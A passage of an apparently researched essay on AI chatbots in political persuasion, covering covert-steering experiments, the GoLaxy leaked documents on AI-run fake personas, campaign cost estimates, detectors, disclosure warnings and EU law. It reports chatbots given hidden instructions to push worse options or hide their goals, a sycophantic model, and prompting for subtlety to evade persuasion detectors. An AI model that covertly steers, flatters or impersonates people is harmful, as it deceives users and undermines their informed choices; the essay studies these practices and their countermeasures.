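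Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for a single policy. But whoever controls the chatbot can produce a small effect for very little money. If a company with 100 million American users pushed one side of an evenly divided issue, and the real effect on those who disagree were 1 percentage point, about 500,000 people would change sides. The company would risk a scandal, though, and the topic would have to keep coming up.

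Covert steering seems more powerful when people ask a chatbot for advice on the decision it has been instructed to influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones, and more than three quarters of the people who used them still called them helpful.

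The people who got advice about fitness trackers had asked for it and probably had no firm view on the subject, whereas the covert political chatbot argued against opinions people already held. The closest political case is a voter who asks a chatbot which candidate to choose for county treasurer. Nobody in either experiment asked that kind of question, but the voter has raised the topic, has no strong opinion and is about to act, which are the features that made steering effective.

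Chatbots with no hidden instruction are less of a worry. Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from models that weren't instructed to argue a side, and could rule out any effect as large as the minimum they had decided in advance would matter.

### What the GoLaxy documents show

Some influence operations claim to tailor messages far more precisely than American campaigns do. One of the best documented belongs to GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson released an archive of the company's leaked internal papers through Vanderbilt University.

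According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the 399 pages describe software that collects millions of data points from social media, builds psychological profiles and uses generative AI to run fake people online. Brett Goldstein, one of the two researchers, told The Record that a decade earlier such work meant sorting people into groups by 10 or 20 variables. The documents describe personas that are each made for a single target and adapt as the target responds. The AI Incident Database reports that GoLaxy calls the software the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, and claims it can target individual users.

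If the documents are genuine, GoLaxy had collected more than enough information to choose a partisan tone. The documents include profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. For Taiwan, the company had profiles of over 5,000 accounts and charts of government institutions that recorded their political leanings and attitudes to China, as The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reports.

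It is less clear what GoLaxy did with the data. Its active operations appear to have been limited to the Indo-Pacific region, so the American profiles show an interest in Americans but not a campaign aimed at them. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the Taiwanese research organisation Doublethink Lab analysed the papers and concluded that the company monitored public opinion during Taiwanese elections and ran campaigns meant to divide society. GoLaxy denies providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the Chinese government directly controls the company, though its work seems to follow Beijing's priorities. Axios could not independently verify the papers when it published *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered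 era* (2025), before Vanderbilt released the archive.

None of these reports measures whether the personas changed anyone's opinion or how many people read their posts. The papers are also a poor guide to effectiveness, because a company that wants government contracts has reason to exaggerate what its product can do.

The covert operations whose reach outsiders have assessed look weak. OpenAI's first report on such operations using its models, published in 2024, covered five. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such content spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But models were much worse in 2024, and the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught. Investigators are most likely to miss personas that pass for real people. There is no public evidence that profiling of this kind has changed opinions,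 but that is less reassuring because success is hard to observe.

### Cheap messages and scarce attention

CPS-VO's *Vanderbilt Researchers Warn* summarises Goldstein and Benson's argument that AI has removed the limits of cost and scale in propaganda. A troll farm needs staff to write every post and reply, and many more to run a separate persona for each target, but a model can do the same work for pennies.

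Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, replies that getting someone's attention is much harder than being persuasive. Tadepalli agrees, and adds that people in experiments tend to trust the chatbot by default. On this view, making text easier to produce has little effect, because a shortage of text was never what limited persuasion.

In their trial, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost about $3.63 in advertising and 5 cents in computing, or $3.68 in total. Assuming that each conversation raised the chance of supporting the policy by 5 percentage points in the long run, as in their survey, they divided $3.68 by 0.05 to get about $74 per person persuaded. Advertising accounted for almost 99% of the cost, so free computing would have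 lowered it only to about $73 per person.

Chen and colleagues' comparison with ordinary advertising, at $100 per person moved, is much less certain. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest figure for the advertisements but did not reduce the chatbot's effect. With 14%, advertising would cost only about $7 per person moved. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost from between $48 and $74 to between about $340 and $530. That reduction is probably too large, because someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. Still, the claim that chatbots are cheaper depends mostly on treating the two effects differently.

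Reaching many people was also difficult. When Chen and colleagues offered people a dollar to talk, 73 of the 8,253 who saw the advertisement (fewer than one in 100) wrote at least two messages. Vector Political's texts led to conversations at a similar rate.

A rough calculation for campaign texting shows how much each part matters. Suppose that a campaign texts one million voters, on these assumptions:

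- Each text costs 3 cents. This is a guess.
- 1.7% of voters reply, as in the campaign that Tadepalli cites.
- 15% of those who reply have a long conversation, the middle of Vector Political's range.
- The model costs 5 cents for each voter who replies.
- Each long conversation moves 5% of people to the campaign's side of an issue, as Chen and colleagues assumed. Shorter exchanges move nobody.

The campaign spends $30,000 on texts and $850 on the model. It gets 17,000 replies and 2,550 long conversations, and persuades about 128 people, at a cost of $242 each. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

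| Change | People moved | Cost per person moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | $242 |
| Paid staff write the replies, at $2 per voter | 128 | $502 |
| The model costs nothing | 128 | $235 |
| Personalisation makes conversations 5% more persuasive | 134 | $230 |
| 2% of voters reply instead of 1.7% | 150 | $207 |
| Conversations are twice as persuasive | 255 | $121 |
| Twice as many voters reply | 255 | $124 |

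The second row supports Goldstein and Benson, because replacing paid staff with a model cuts the cost by about half. The saving could be much larger for an operation that runs thousands of personas, each in a continuing conversation. But a campaign can make that saving only once, and after that, cheaper text gains it almost nothing, while more replies or better arguments still help.

The calculation probably overstates the campaign's gains. It assumes that everyone who has a long conversation starts out undecided or opposed, but supporters may be more willing to chat with a candidate's chatbot. It also counts people who change their minds about an issue, and fewer people will change their vote. However, the 5% figure may be too low, because it comes from models that newer ones have surpassed.

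Getting people's attention therefore seems to be the main limit for campaigns, which have to buy it, and for fake accounts, which have to attract it. It limits the owner of a popular chatbot or social media platform much less. Chen and colleagues note that flooding social media with AI posts might be cheaper than inviting people to talk, but their trial didn't test this.

Emotional tailoring might also save a campaign more money in the opening text than in the conversation that follows. By the table's figures, making conversations 5% more persuasive, as personalisation did in the *Science* study, saves $12 per person moved, while raising the reply rate from 1.7% to 2% saves $35. An opening text written in the language of the reader's political side would achieve the larger saving if it persuaded three more people in every thousand to reply. Campaigns send enough opening texts to test this,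 but none has published the results of such a test.

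## Whether readers and software can detect tailoring, and whether warnings help

A campaign that writes to Republicans in one tone and to Democrats in another risks exposure. People could discover that a machine wrote its messages, that the messages use persuasive or emotional techniques, or that the campaign chose their tone to suit the reader. Only the last is evidence of emotional tailoring, and it doesn't follow from the other two. For example, a campaign could send the same furious AI-written text about Mill Road to every voter in town.

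Readers don't have to detect tailoring themselves if someone tells them about it. Researchers have tested short notices that disclose the author, the tailoring or the intention behind a message, and the results have varied widely.

### Recognising AI writing

How easily people recognise AI depends on the setting. In Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, then guessed which it had been. They recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, but they were right about human opponents only 52% of the time, no better than chance. Because they took the other 48% of human opponents for machines, a guess of "AI" would be right only about 61% of the time if half of all opponents were machines.

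A single message gives people less evidence of who wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed Americans policy arguments written by GPT-4o. Among those who saw no label, 31% thought AI had written the text, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. AI text can even seem more genuine than the human text it imitates. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), people judged AI imitations of answers from the BBC programme *Question Time* to be more authentic, relevant and coherent than the actual answers.

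In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98 to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, whether or not they had seen a label saying so. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one.

Recognising AI writing is little help in finding tailoring, though, because a model can write one message for everybody and a campaign worker can write different versions for different readers.

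### Recognising persuasive and emotional techniques

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Persuaficial to test whether software can spot persuasion written by AI. They started with 1,500 English passages that people had marked as persuasive, 500 each from news articles, tweets by diplomats and governments, and arguments on r/changemyview. Four models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then paraphrased each passage, rewrote it to be subtler, rewrote it to be stronger, and wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary of it. With five more languages, the benchmark contains about 65,000 texts.

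The same four models then had to tell the persuasive texts from an equal number of passages that people had marked as not persuasive. The table shows F1 scores for two of the models.

| Persuasive texts | GPT-4.1 Mini, news | Gemini 2.0 Flash, news | GPT-4.1 Mini, Reddit | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Paraphrased by AI | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
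| Rewritten to be subtler | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Rewritten to be stronger | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Written from a summary | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Across all English texts and detectors, subtle persuasion lowered detectors' scores by about 20% on average, while the stronger versions raised them by 5% and texts written from a summary raised them by 10%. The other five languages showed the same pattern. A model told only to persuade writes overtly persuasive text, which is easy to spot, but a campaign can avoid this by adding a sentence to the prompt asking for subtlety.

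The scores make the detectors look better than they are. Half of the texts are persuasive, so a detector that always answered "persuasive" would score 0.67. Gemini's scores on Reddit arguments are all close to that, so their consistency doesn't show that it can detect persuasion. GPT-4.1 Mini's drop from 0.74 to 0.40 on news also understates how much worse it did on the subtle versions. The non-persuasive passages were the same in both comparisons, so the scores imply that it caught fewer than half as many subtle versions as originals.

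Nobody measured whether the subtle texts would still change readers' minds. Trained annotators checked 400 of the generated texts and judged that nearly 98% were persuasive and followed the instructions, but a technique too subtle for a detector to find may also be too subtle to affect a reader. The detectors were also fairly small or old models. Newer detectors should do better, but the models that write the texts should also get better at writing subtly.

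The AI texts used a more varied vocabulary than human-written persuasion, repeated fewer words and contained more commas and dashes. The subtle versions used "might" more often, and the stronger ones used more words like "faster" and "best". Modzelewski and colleagues did not try to separate signs of persuasion from signs of AI writing in general, so a tool built on these differences might well flag AI-written text that isn't persuasive, such as a recipe.

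Software is reasonably good at naming the emotion a message appeals to. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini label 236 arguments with one of seven kinds of appeal, such as fear, pity or anger, or with none. The model's average F1 score was 0.72, and its ratings of how strong the appeals were correlated at 0.69 with people's ratings. Both figures were lower for arguments written by people, at 0.67 and 0.56.

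Judging whether an appeal is justified, for instance whether a danger is serious enough to warrant the fear, is much harder. GPT-5.4-mini's judgements correlated with people's at 0.31, and DeepSeek-V3.2's at 0.35. Part of the difficulty is that people also disagree with each other. Correlations between individual raters ranged from about 0.29 to 0.39 across the scales.

The strength of an emotional appeal is a poor guide to whether it is justified. Chen and Eger compared 893 pairs of arguments with the same context but different emotional strength. People found the stronger appeal less justified in only 21% of the pairs. A filter that blocked the angriest messages would therefore often block ones that readers consider reasonable.

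Another kind of software tries to predict which messages will persuade. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, had language models rate replies from r/changemyview on eight qualities, then trained a classifier to distinguish replies that had earned a delta from similar ones that had not. The best version was right 83% of the time, compared with 57 to 65% when the researchers asked a language model which reply was more persuasive. The most useful clues were how much curiosity or surprise a reply aroused and how much people would want to share it. How positive or negative it sounded was less useful, so a detector that measures only angry or cheerful tone may miss many of the messages that change minds.

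### Why a single message cannot reveal tailoring

The angry Mill Road text reads the same whether the campaign sent it only to Republicans or to everyone. To find out which, someone has to collect and compare the messages that different people received.

Researchers could audit a campaign for tailoring by setting up test accounts that look like Democrats and Republicans but are otherwise alike, signing them all up for the campaign's texts, and comparing the tone of what arrives. When people wrote the texts by hand, two different texts were enough to show that the campaign had two versions. A language model may word every message differently even without any information about the reader, so auditors have to show that the differences depend on the account's apparent party.

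Suppose that 70% of the texts a campaign sends to Republicans are angry, compared with 40% of those it sends to Democrats, and that auditors collect one text per account. If their software recognised anger perfectly, about 40 accounts per party would give them an 80% chance of finding the difference. If it misclassified one text in five, the rates would appear to be 62% and 44%, and they would need nearly 120 accounts per party, which is still practical. Software that often misjudges individual texts can therefore be good enough for an audit, as long as it makes the same kinds of mistakes on texts to both parties.

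Researchers could also detect tailoring without test accounts if a public archive of advertisements recorded every version and who saw it. The political advertisements in Carrella and colleagues' experiments came from a pool of 1,552 that had run on Facebook in Britain. But Facebook's software chooses who in an audience sees an advertisement, as critics of the beauty campaign pointed out, so an angry one might reach mostly Republicans even if the advertiser meant it for everybody. An archive would also miss text messages and private chats. To audit a chatbot, researchers would have to send it the same replies from every account, because it responds to what people write.

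Software could also compare a message with its reader. Carrella and colleagues describe a tool that estimates, from an advertisement's text, how much it would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. The tool warns readers when an advertisement matches their own personality suspiciously well. But many advertisements match by chance. Suppose the tool flags a third of untailored advertisements and every tailored one. If 50 of the 1,000 advertisements someone sees are tailored, it will flag those 50 and about 317 others, so only about 14% of its warnings will be right.

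A similar tool for partisan tone would probably do worse, because Republicans get many messages from Republican campaigns, and these tend to sound Republican even if nobody tailored them.

Taking a personality test can help people recognise advertisements targeted at their personality. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) showed 284 women in Britain ten advertisements from the beauty campaign, half aimed at extraverts and half at introverts, and asked which ones targeted their own personality. Women who had just taken an extraversion test and seen their score got 90% right, compared with 64% for those who had taken an unrelated test. In a second experiment, taking the extraversion test helped even when women didn't see their score, but reading a description of extraversion did not help.

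The task was easier than spotting tailoring in real life because the researchers told the women to look for it. They didn't measure whether the women who spotted a match were less persuaded. People know which party they support without taking a test, but to spot political tailoring they must also recognise a partisan tone. Readers in the role-play experiment mostly couldn't tell which party GPT-4 was playing.

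### Labels that name the author

Gallegos and colleagues tested whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive. Each of their 1,601 participants read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed that effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it probably didn't remove more than about a fifth of it.

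People had noticed the label, and 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the persuasiveness of evidence-based arguments doesn't depend much on who wrote them, and that a label might weaken a personal or targeted message more. That seems plausible for emotional tailoring, since a line like "it should make every one of us furious" is odd to read from a machine. But Noels and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated personality-matched messages about as persuasive with an AI label as without one.

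Labels also made no difference in live conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinions moved by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and by 12.6 points among those who saw no label. Nearly everyone shown the label remembered it, but they would have known they were talking to a machine anyway.

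Labeling a message as AI-written might even help the persuader. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which everyone read an argument against their own view; a supporter of vaccines, for example, would read a case against vaccination. People were more open to the argument, and more willing to share it, if they believed an AI had written it. They saw AI as better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. However, these experiments measured openness to a message, and Gallegos and colleagues found no such advantage for the AI label when they measured opinions directly.

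By contrast, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot was more persuasive when people thought it was a person. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed in. Their confidence in it fell by about 7 points if they thought they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 if they thought the same chatbot was a person. Participants also considered the supposed person more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have removed some of the most sceptical participants from that group. However, the excluded people had started with similar beliefs.

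Ballot and colleagues think their result may differ from earlier ones because it concerned health and because people are growing warier of AI. But they compared an honest label with a lie. Their result suggests that invented people like those on Reddit may gain something by passing as human, but not that labelling an ordinary chatbot would make it less persuasive.

### Warnings about tailoring and flattery

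Carrella and colleagues warned people about the tailoring itself. In three studies of 432 to 669 people, each participant rated five political advertisements that didn't match their personality and ten that did. Half of the matching ones had a pop-up warning. In the last two studies, the researchers used the pop-up to warn people that the advertisement's style seemed designed to appeal to them, probably because of microtargeting. The table shows average persuasiveness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

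| Advertisement | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not matched | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Matched, with a warning | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Matched, without a warning | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

On average, the warning removed about a quarter of the advantage of matching, and the reduction was statistically significant only in the last study. The researchers conclude that the warning had no practical effect, because even its largest plausible effect was under 0.126 points. But an effect close to that limit would be large relative to the effect of matching itself, which added only 0.15 to 0.22 points. Their intervals are compatible with the warning having removed as much as 40% of the advantage in the first study and about two-thirds in the other two. Still, the warning clearly didn't eliminate the advantage.

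The wording may be part of the reason, because some people could take "this suits your personality" as a recommendation. The participants also knew that the researchers had matched the advertisements to their own answers in an earlier survey, which is less alarming than being profiled in secret.

Warnings may be especially weak against influence that works through feelings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than the others did, but felt just as understood. The banner had no measurable effect on how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends,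 although the study can't rule out a small effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes what people think of a chatbot but not how understood they feel. If so, a warning may also do little against a message that works by expressing anger the reader already feels. But the people in this experiment were hearing what they wanted to hear, so they had less reason to resist than someone reading an argument against their own view.

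### Warnings about the intent to persuade

Warnings about the intent to persuade have worked much better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a few sentences about language models in general, which explained that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

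In the first experiment, 1,992 people talked to GPT-4.1 about housing. The researchers told the model, at random, to use either facts or emotional appeals. The model argued against the person's starting position, or in a random direction if they started near the middle. The outcome was an average of answers to four questions about housing and a choice of which of two organisations should get $100. The warning reduced the shift towards the model's side by 1.81 points (95% interval 0.74 to 2.89).

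In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. The same general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points (−0.04 to 6.51). A longer version, which also named the side the model would argue for, reduced it by 3.50 points (0.06 to 6.93). Naming the side made no detectable difference (P = 0.86), although the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 3 points.

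Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48.1%, with an interval of 36.8 to 59.5%. People's trust in AI in general did not fall measurably, so the warnings don't seem to have worked by reducing that trust.

The 48.1% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. The researchers calculated it by dividing the warning's effect by the shift among people who saw no warning, and some of that shift was probably not persuasion. The model argued against people's starting positions, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. If part of the shift came from this, the warning removed more than 48% of the real persuasion. But when the researchers combined the results in points, the reduction was only 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point shift without a warning. The calculations weight the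 two experiments and the topics differently, so "about half" is best taken as a rough figure.

The first experiment tested the warning against both emotional appeals and facts, but its results are too imprecise to rule out a much weaker effect against emotion. Judging by the precision of the overall result, a comparison of the emotional and factual halves would have a margin of error of about 2 points, which is more than the warning's entire effect. Orchinik and Rand charted the two halves separately and found that the warning's effect varied no more than chance would produce across all 32 combinations of warning, strategy and topic (P = 0.97). But 30 of those 32 estimates come from small groups in the second experiment, which did not vary the strategy.

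The British chatbot experiment independently supports warning people about intent. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a third group saw the AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so leaving early doesn't explain the smaller shift. The order to hide the goal would make most people suspicious, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from that order.

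### Why the source matters less than the intent

The British experiment used the same chatbot and card design to compare a notice that the chatbot was an AI with a notice about intent. People who learn that a chatbot is an AI still don't know what its sender wants, and many seem to assume that an AI wants nothing. A notice about intent corrects that assumption and gives them a reason to look for what the chatbot has left out.

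This may also explain why a general warning that AI systems can be biased had no measurable effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on mistaken economic beliefs, a result that seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's. A biased source may simply be mistaken, without the motive of somebody who prompts a model to persuade. The subject matter could be another reason, since Orchinik and Rand tested political attitudes and caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

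The pop-ups about microtargeting mentioned a motive, but they appeared on political advertisements, which people already know are meant to persuade. If a warning works by revealing an intent that people hadn't suspected, it should help most with an everyday chatbot that quietly argues for one side, and least with an open advertisement. Nobody appears to have tested a warning that a sender chose a message's emotional tone to suit the reader's party. A promising version would show readers the text that the other party's supporters received, so they could compare the two.

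Readers may not need to know about the tailoring, though, if they know that a chatbot is trying to change their mind. The notice about intent in the British experiment reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, about 16 times the 0.43 points that personalisation added in the *Science* study. This protection lasts for at least one conversation, but it may weaken as people get used to such notices.

Warnings can also weaken honest persuasion. Neither Orchinik and Rand's work nor the experiment in Britain tested whether people became better at resisting false claims in particular, so a health service's chatbot might lose as much influence as a propagandist's. The British participants who saw the chatbot's instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, so campaigns have good reason not to publish such instructions voluntarily.

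## Disclosure rules and bans in law and company policy

Suppose the Mill Road campaign buys data on the town's residents and has a language model guess which party each supports. The campaign texts the angry message to likely Republicans and the hopeful one to likely Democrats, and the model answers anyone who replies. The recipients don't know that a machine wrote the text, that the campaign guessed their politics, or that their neighbours got the same facts in a different emotional tone.

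The Mill Road campaign would probably be breaking the law in the European Union, mostly because of how it used people's data, but probably not in most of the United States. No rule in either place clearly requires the campaign to tell people that it chose the tone to suit them.

### EU limits on political targeting

The most relevant EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2024/900*, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from political actors, such as parties and candidates, and other messages designed to influence a vote or a law. This includes campaign messages in local referendums, such as one on a speed limit.

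Every paid political advertisement needs a label that names the sponsor and the relevant vote and states whether the sponsor used targeting. A longer notice gives the amount spent and the source of the money. If the targeting used personal data, Article 19 also requires an explanation of the targeting's logic, including the groups targeted, the kinds of data used, the reasons for the targeting, and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the advertisement. The sponsor doesn't have to disclose whether AI wrote the text or how versions of the advertisement differ.

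For text messages, the rules on labels and notices would apply to a texting firm that the campaign hired but not to the campaign's own staff, because they cover only advertising services. The limits on targeting also cover in-house work, but only for "online" political advertising, a term the Regulation does not define. A WhatsApp message would presumably count as online, but it is less certain that an ordinary SMS would.

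Article 18 allows targeting with personal data on three conditions. The sender must have collected the data directly from the person, the person must have explicitly agreed to the use of that data for political advertising, and the targeting must not involve profiling with sensitive data, which include political opinions, religion, ethnicity and health. The Mill Road campaign meets none of these conditions. Asking for consent would not make its profiling legal, because the ban on profiling by political opinion applies even to people who have agreed to it.

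A campaign whose model inferred voters' political beliefs only from harmless-looking data, such as shopping habits, would still be profiling them illegally. According to the Regulation's preamble, sorting people by political belief counts as sensitive profiling whatever data the sender starts from, and whether or not the guess is right.

Parties and other non-profit bodies may write to their own members, former members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, unless they use personal data to choose which messages those people receive. A party that sent an angry newsletter to its angrier members and a hopeful one to the rest would lose this exemption. This clause is the closest the Regulation comes to covering tailored wording rather than the choice of audience.

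A campaign can still match tone to audience without using personal data. It could place the angry advertisement on a conservative newspaper's website and the hopeful one on a liberal newspaper's. This old practice is less precise than guessing each reader's party, but the targeting rules don't cover it.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online platforms, contains a similar ban. Article 26 bars platforms from showing advertisements of any kind based on profiling that uses sensitive data. It also requires platforms to tell users the main parameters that determined who sees an advertisement. Article 26 doesn't cover the Mill Road texts because they don't appear on a platform.

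The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does apply to the campaign's texts. It forbids using data about people's political opinions without their explicit consent or another listed exception, and it lets people ask an organisation what data it holds on them. A suspicious resident could find out that the campaign had listed them as a Republican, but probably not that it had sent them such an angry text for that reason.

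### How Meta and Google responded

The two largest sellers of online advertising decided to stop serving political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. Google announced its decision in November 2024. Kroeber-Riel (2024), in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, argued for the company that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale, that nobody had dependable data on every local election in 27 countries, and that technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline.

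Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, though politicians can still publish unpaid posts. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company objected particularly to the EU's limits on targeting, which it called a threat to personalised advertising.

Enforcement has been incomplete. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that Irish politicians' advertisements were still appearing almost a year after the ban, and that Meta rejected them when somebody pointed them out. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures to enforce the rules during Hungary's April 2026 election. The ban has also blocked advertisements it was not meant to cover. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Meta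 removed thousands of news outlets' promotional posts, including subscription offers and cultural coverage.

Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that the Regulation has backfired. It blames lawmakers for adding limits on targeting to what should have been a law about transparency. Before Germany's 2025 election, the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much, so the end of paid advertising hurt the AfD's rivals more. Who Targets Me thinks this probably helped shape the later state election in Saxony-Anhalt, but that is hard to establish because political advertisements usually have little effect on votes. The group is right, though, that the advertisements had been unusually easy to inspect,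 since Meta's public library showed who paid for them and whom they targeted.

The EU is building its own archive of political ads. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that a pilot version opened on 12 October 2026 for voluntary use. Publishers won't have to use it until its official launch, and the Commission has not announced a date for that. Once the archive is running, it could give researchers the different versions of ads they need to audit tone. But it will contain little from Meta or Google while they stay out of the EU political ad market, and it won't include text messages that campaigns send in-house.

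### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. A practice is banned only if it meets every condition in the article, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* by the law firm Arthur Cox.

| Condition | The Mill Road texts |
|---|---|
| Somebody supplies or uses an AI system | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable |
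| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, since both versions give the relevant facts |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Perhaps a few people, but hard to prove |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Almost certainly not met |

The second condition is the most relevant to emotional tailoring. Freshfields, another law firm, cites an example from the Commission's guidance in which an AI system plays background sounds or images that make people more anxious and so influence what they do. The angry Mill Road text is also meant to change the reader's mood, but through words the reader can see and judge. A claim of deception might be stronger, because both texts mention "our children", which implies that a local parent wrote them, and the guidance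 treats a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative as deceptive.

The campaign could not defend itself simply by denying any intent to manipulate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a manipulative effect can be enough for the ban to apply. But the last two conditions make the ban hard to use against political persuasion. If tailoring moves opinion by half a point on average, no individual voter can show that the tone changed their vote, and it is hard to identify anyone whom a 25 mph speed limit would significantly harm.

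The guidance also describes advertisements that AI personalises to users' preferences as "not inherently manipulative", so long as they avoid the banned techniques and don't exploit vulnerabilities, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, but it doesn't list support for a political party. A model that frightened elderly voters because of their age would therefore be more likely to fall under that ban than one that angered Republicans because of their party.

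In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation added bans to Article 5 on generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but none on political persuasion.

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems may matter more to campaigns. They cover systems intended to influence how people vote, if voters are directly exposed to the output. This would include a model that texts voters but not software that plans canvassers' routes. The rules require risk management, records and human oversight. The Omnibus postponed these duties for campaign systems until 2 December 2027.

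### What the AI Act requires senders to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act contains four transparency duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets them, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. All four duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with one delay for older systems.

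**Chatbots.** Article 50(1) requires the company that provides an interactive AI system to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Mill Road model would count as interactive because it answers replies, even though it started the conversation, but a one-way text that nobody can answer would not. The duty doesn't apply if campaign staff properly review the model's replies and send them themselves, but merely being able to step in is not enough. The Commission also expects AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for, so a voter should learn both that a machine is writing and that it is acting for the Mill Road campaign.

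Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark is meant for software, so a voter reading the text would not see it.

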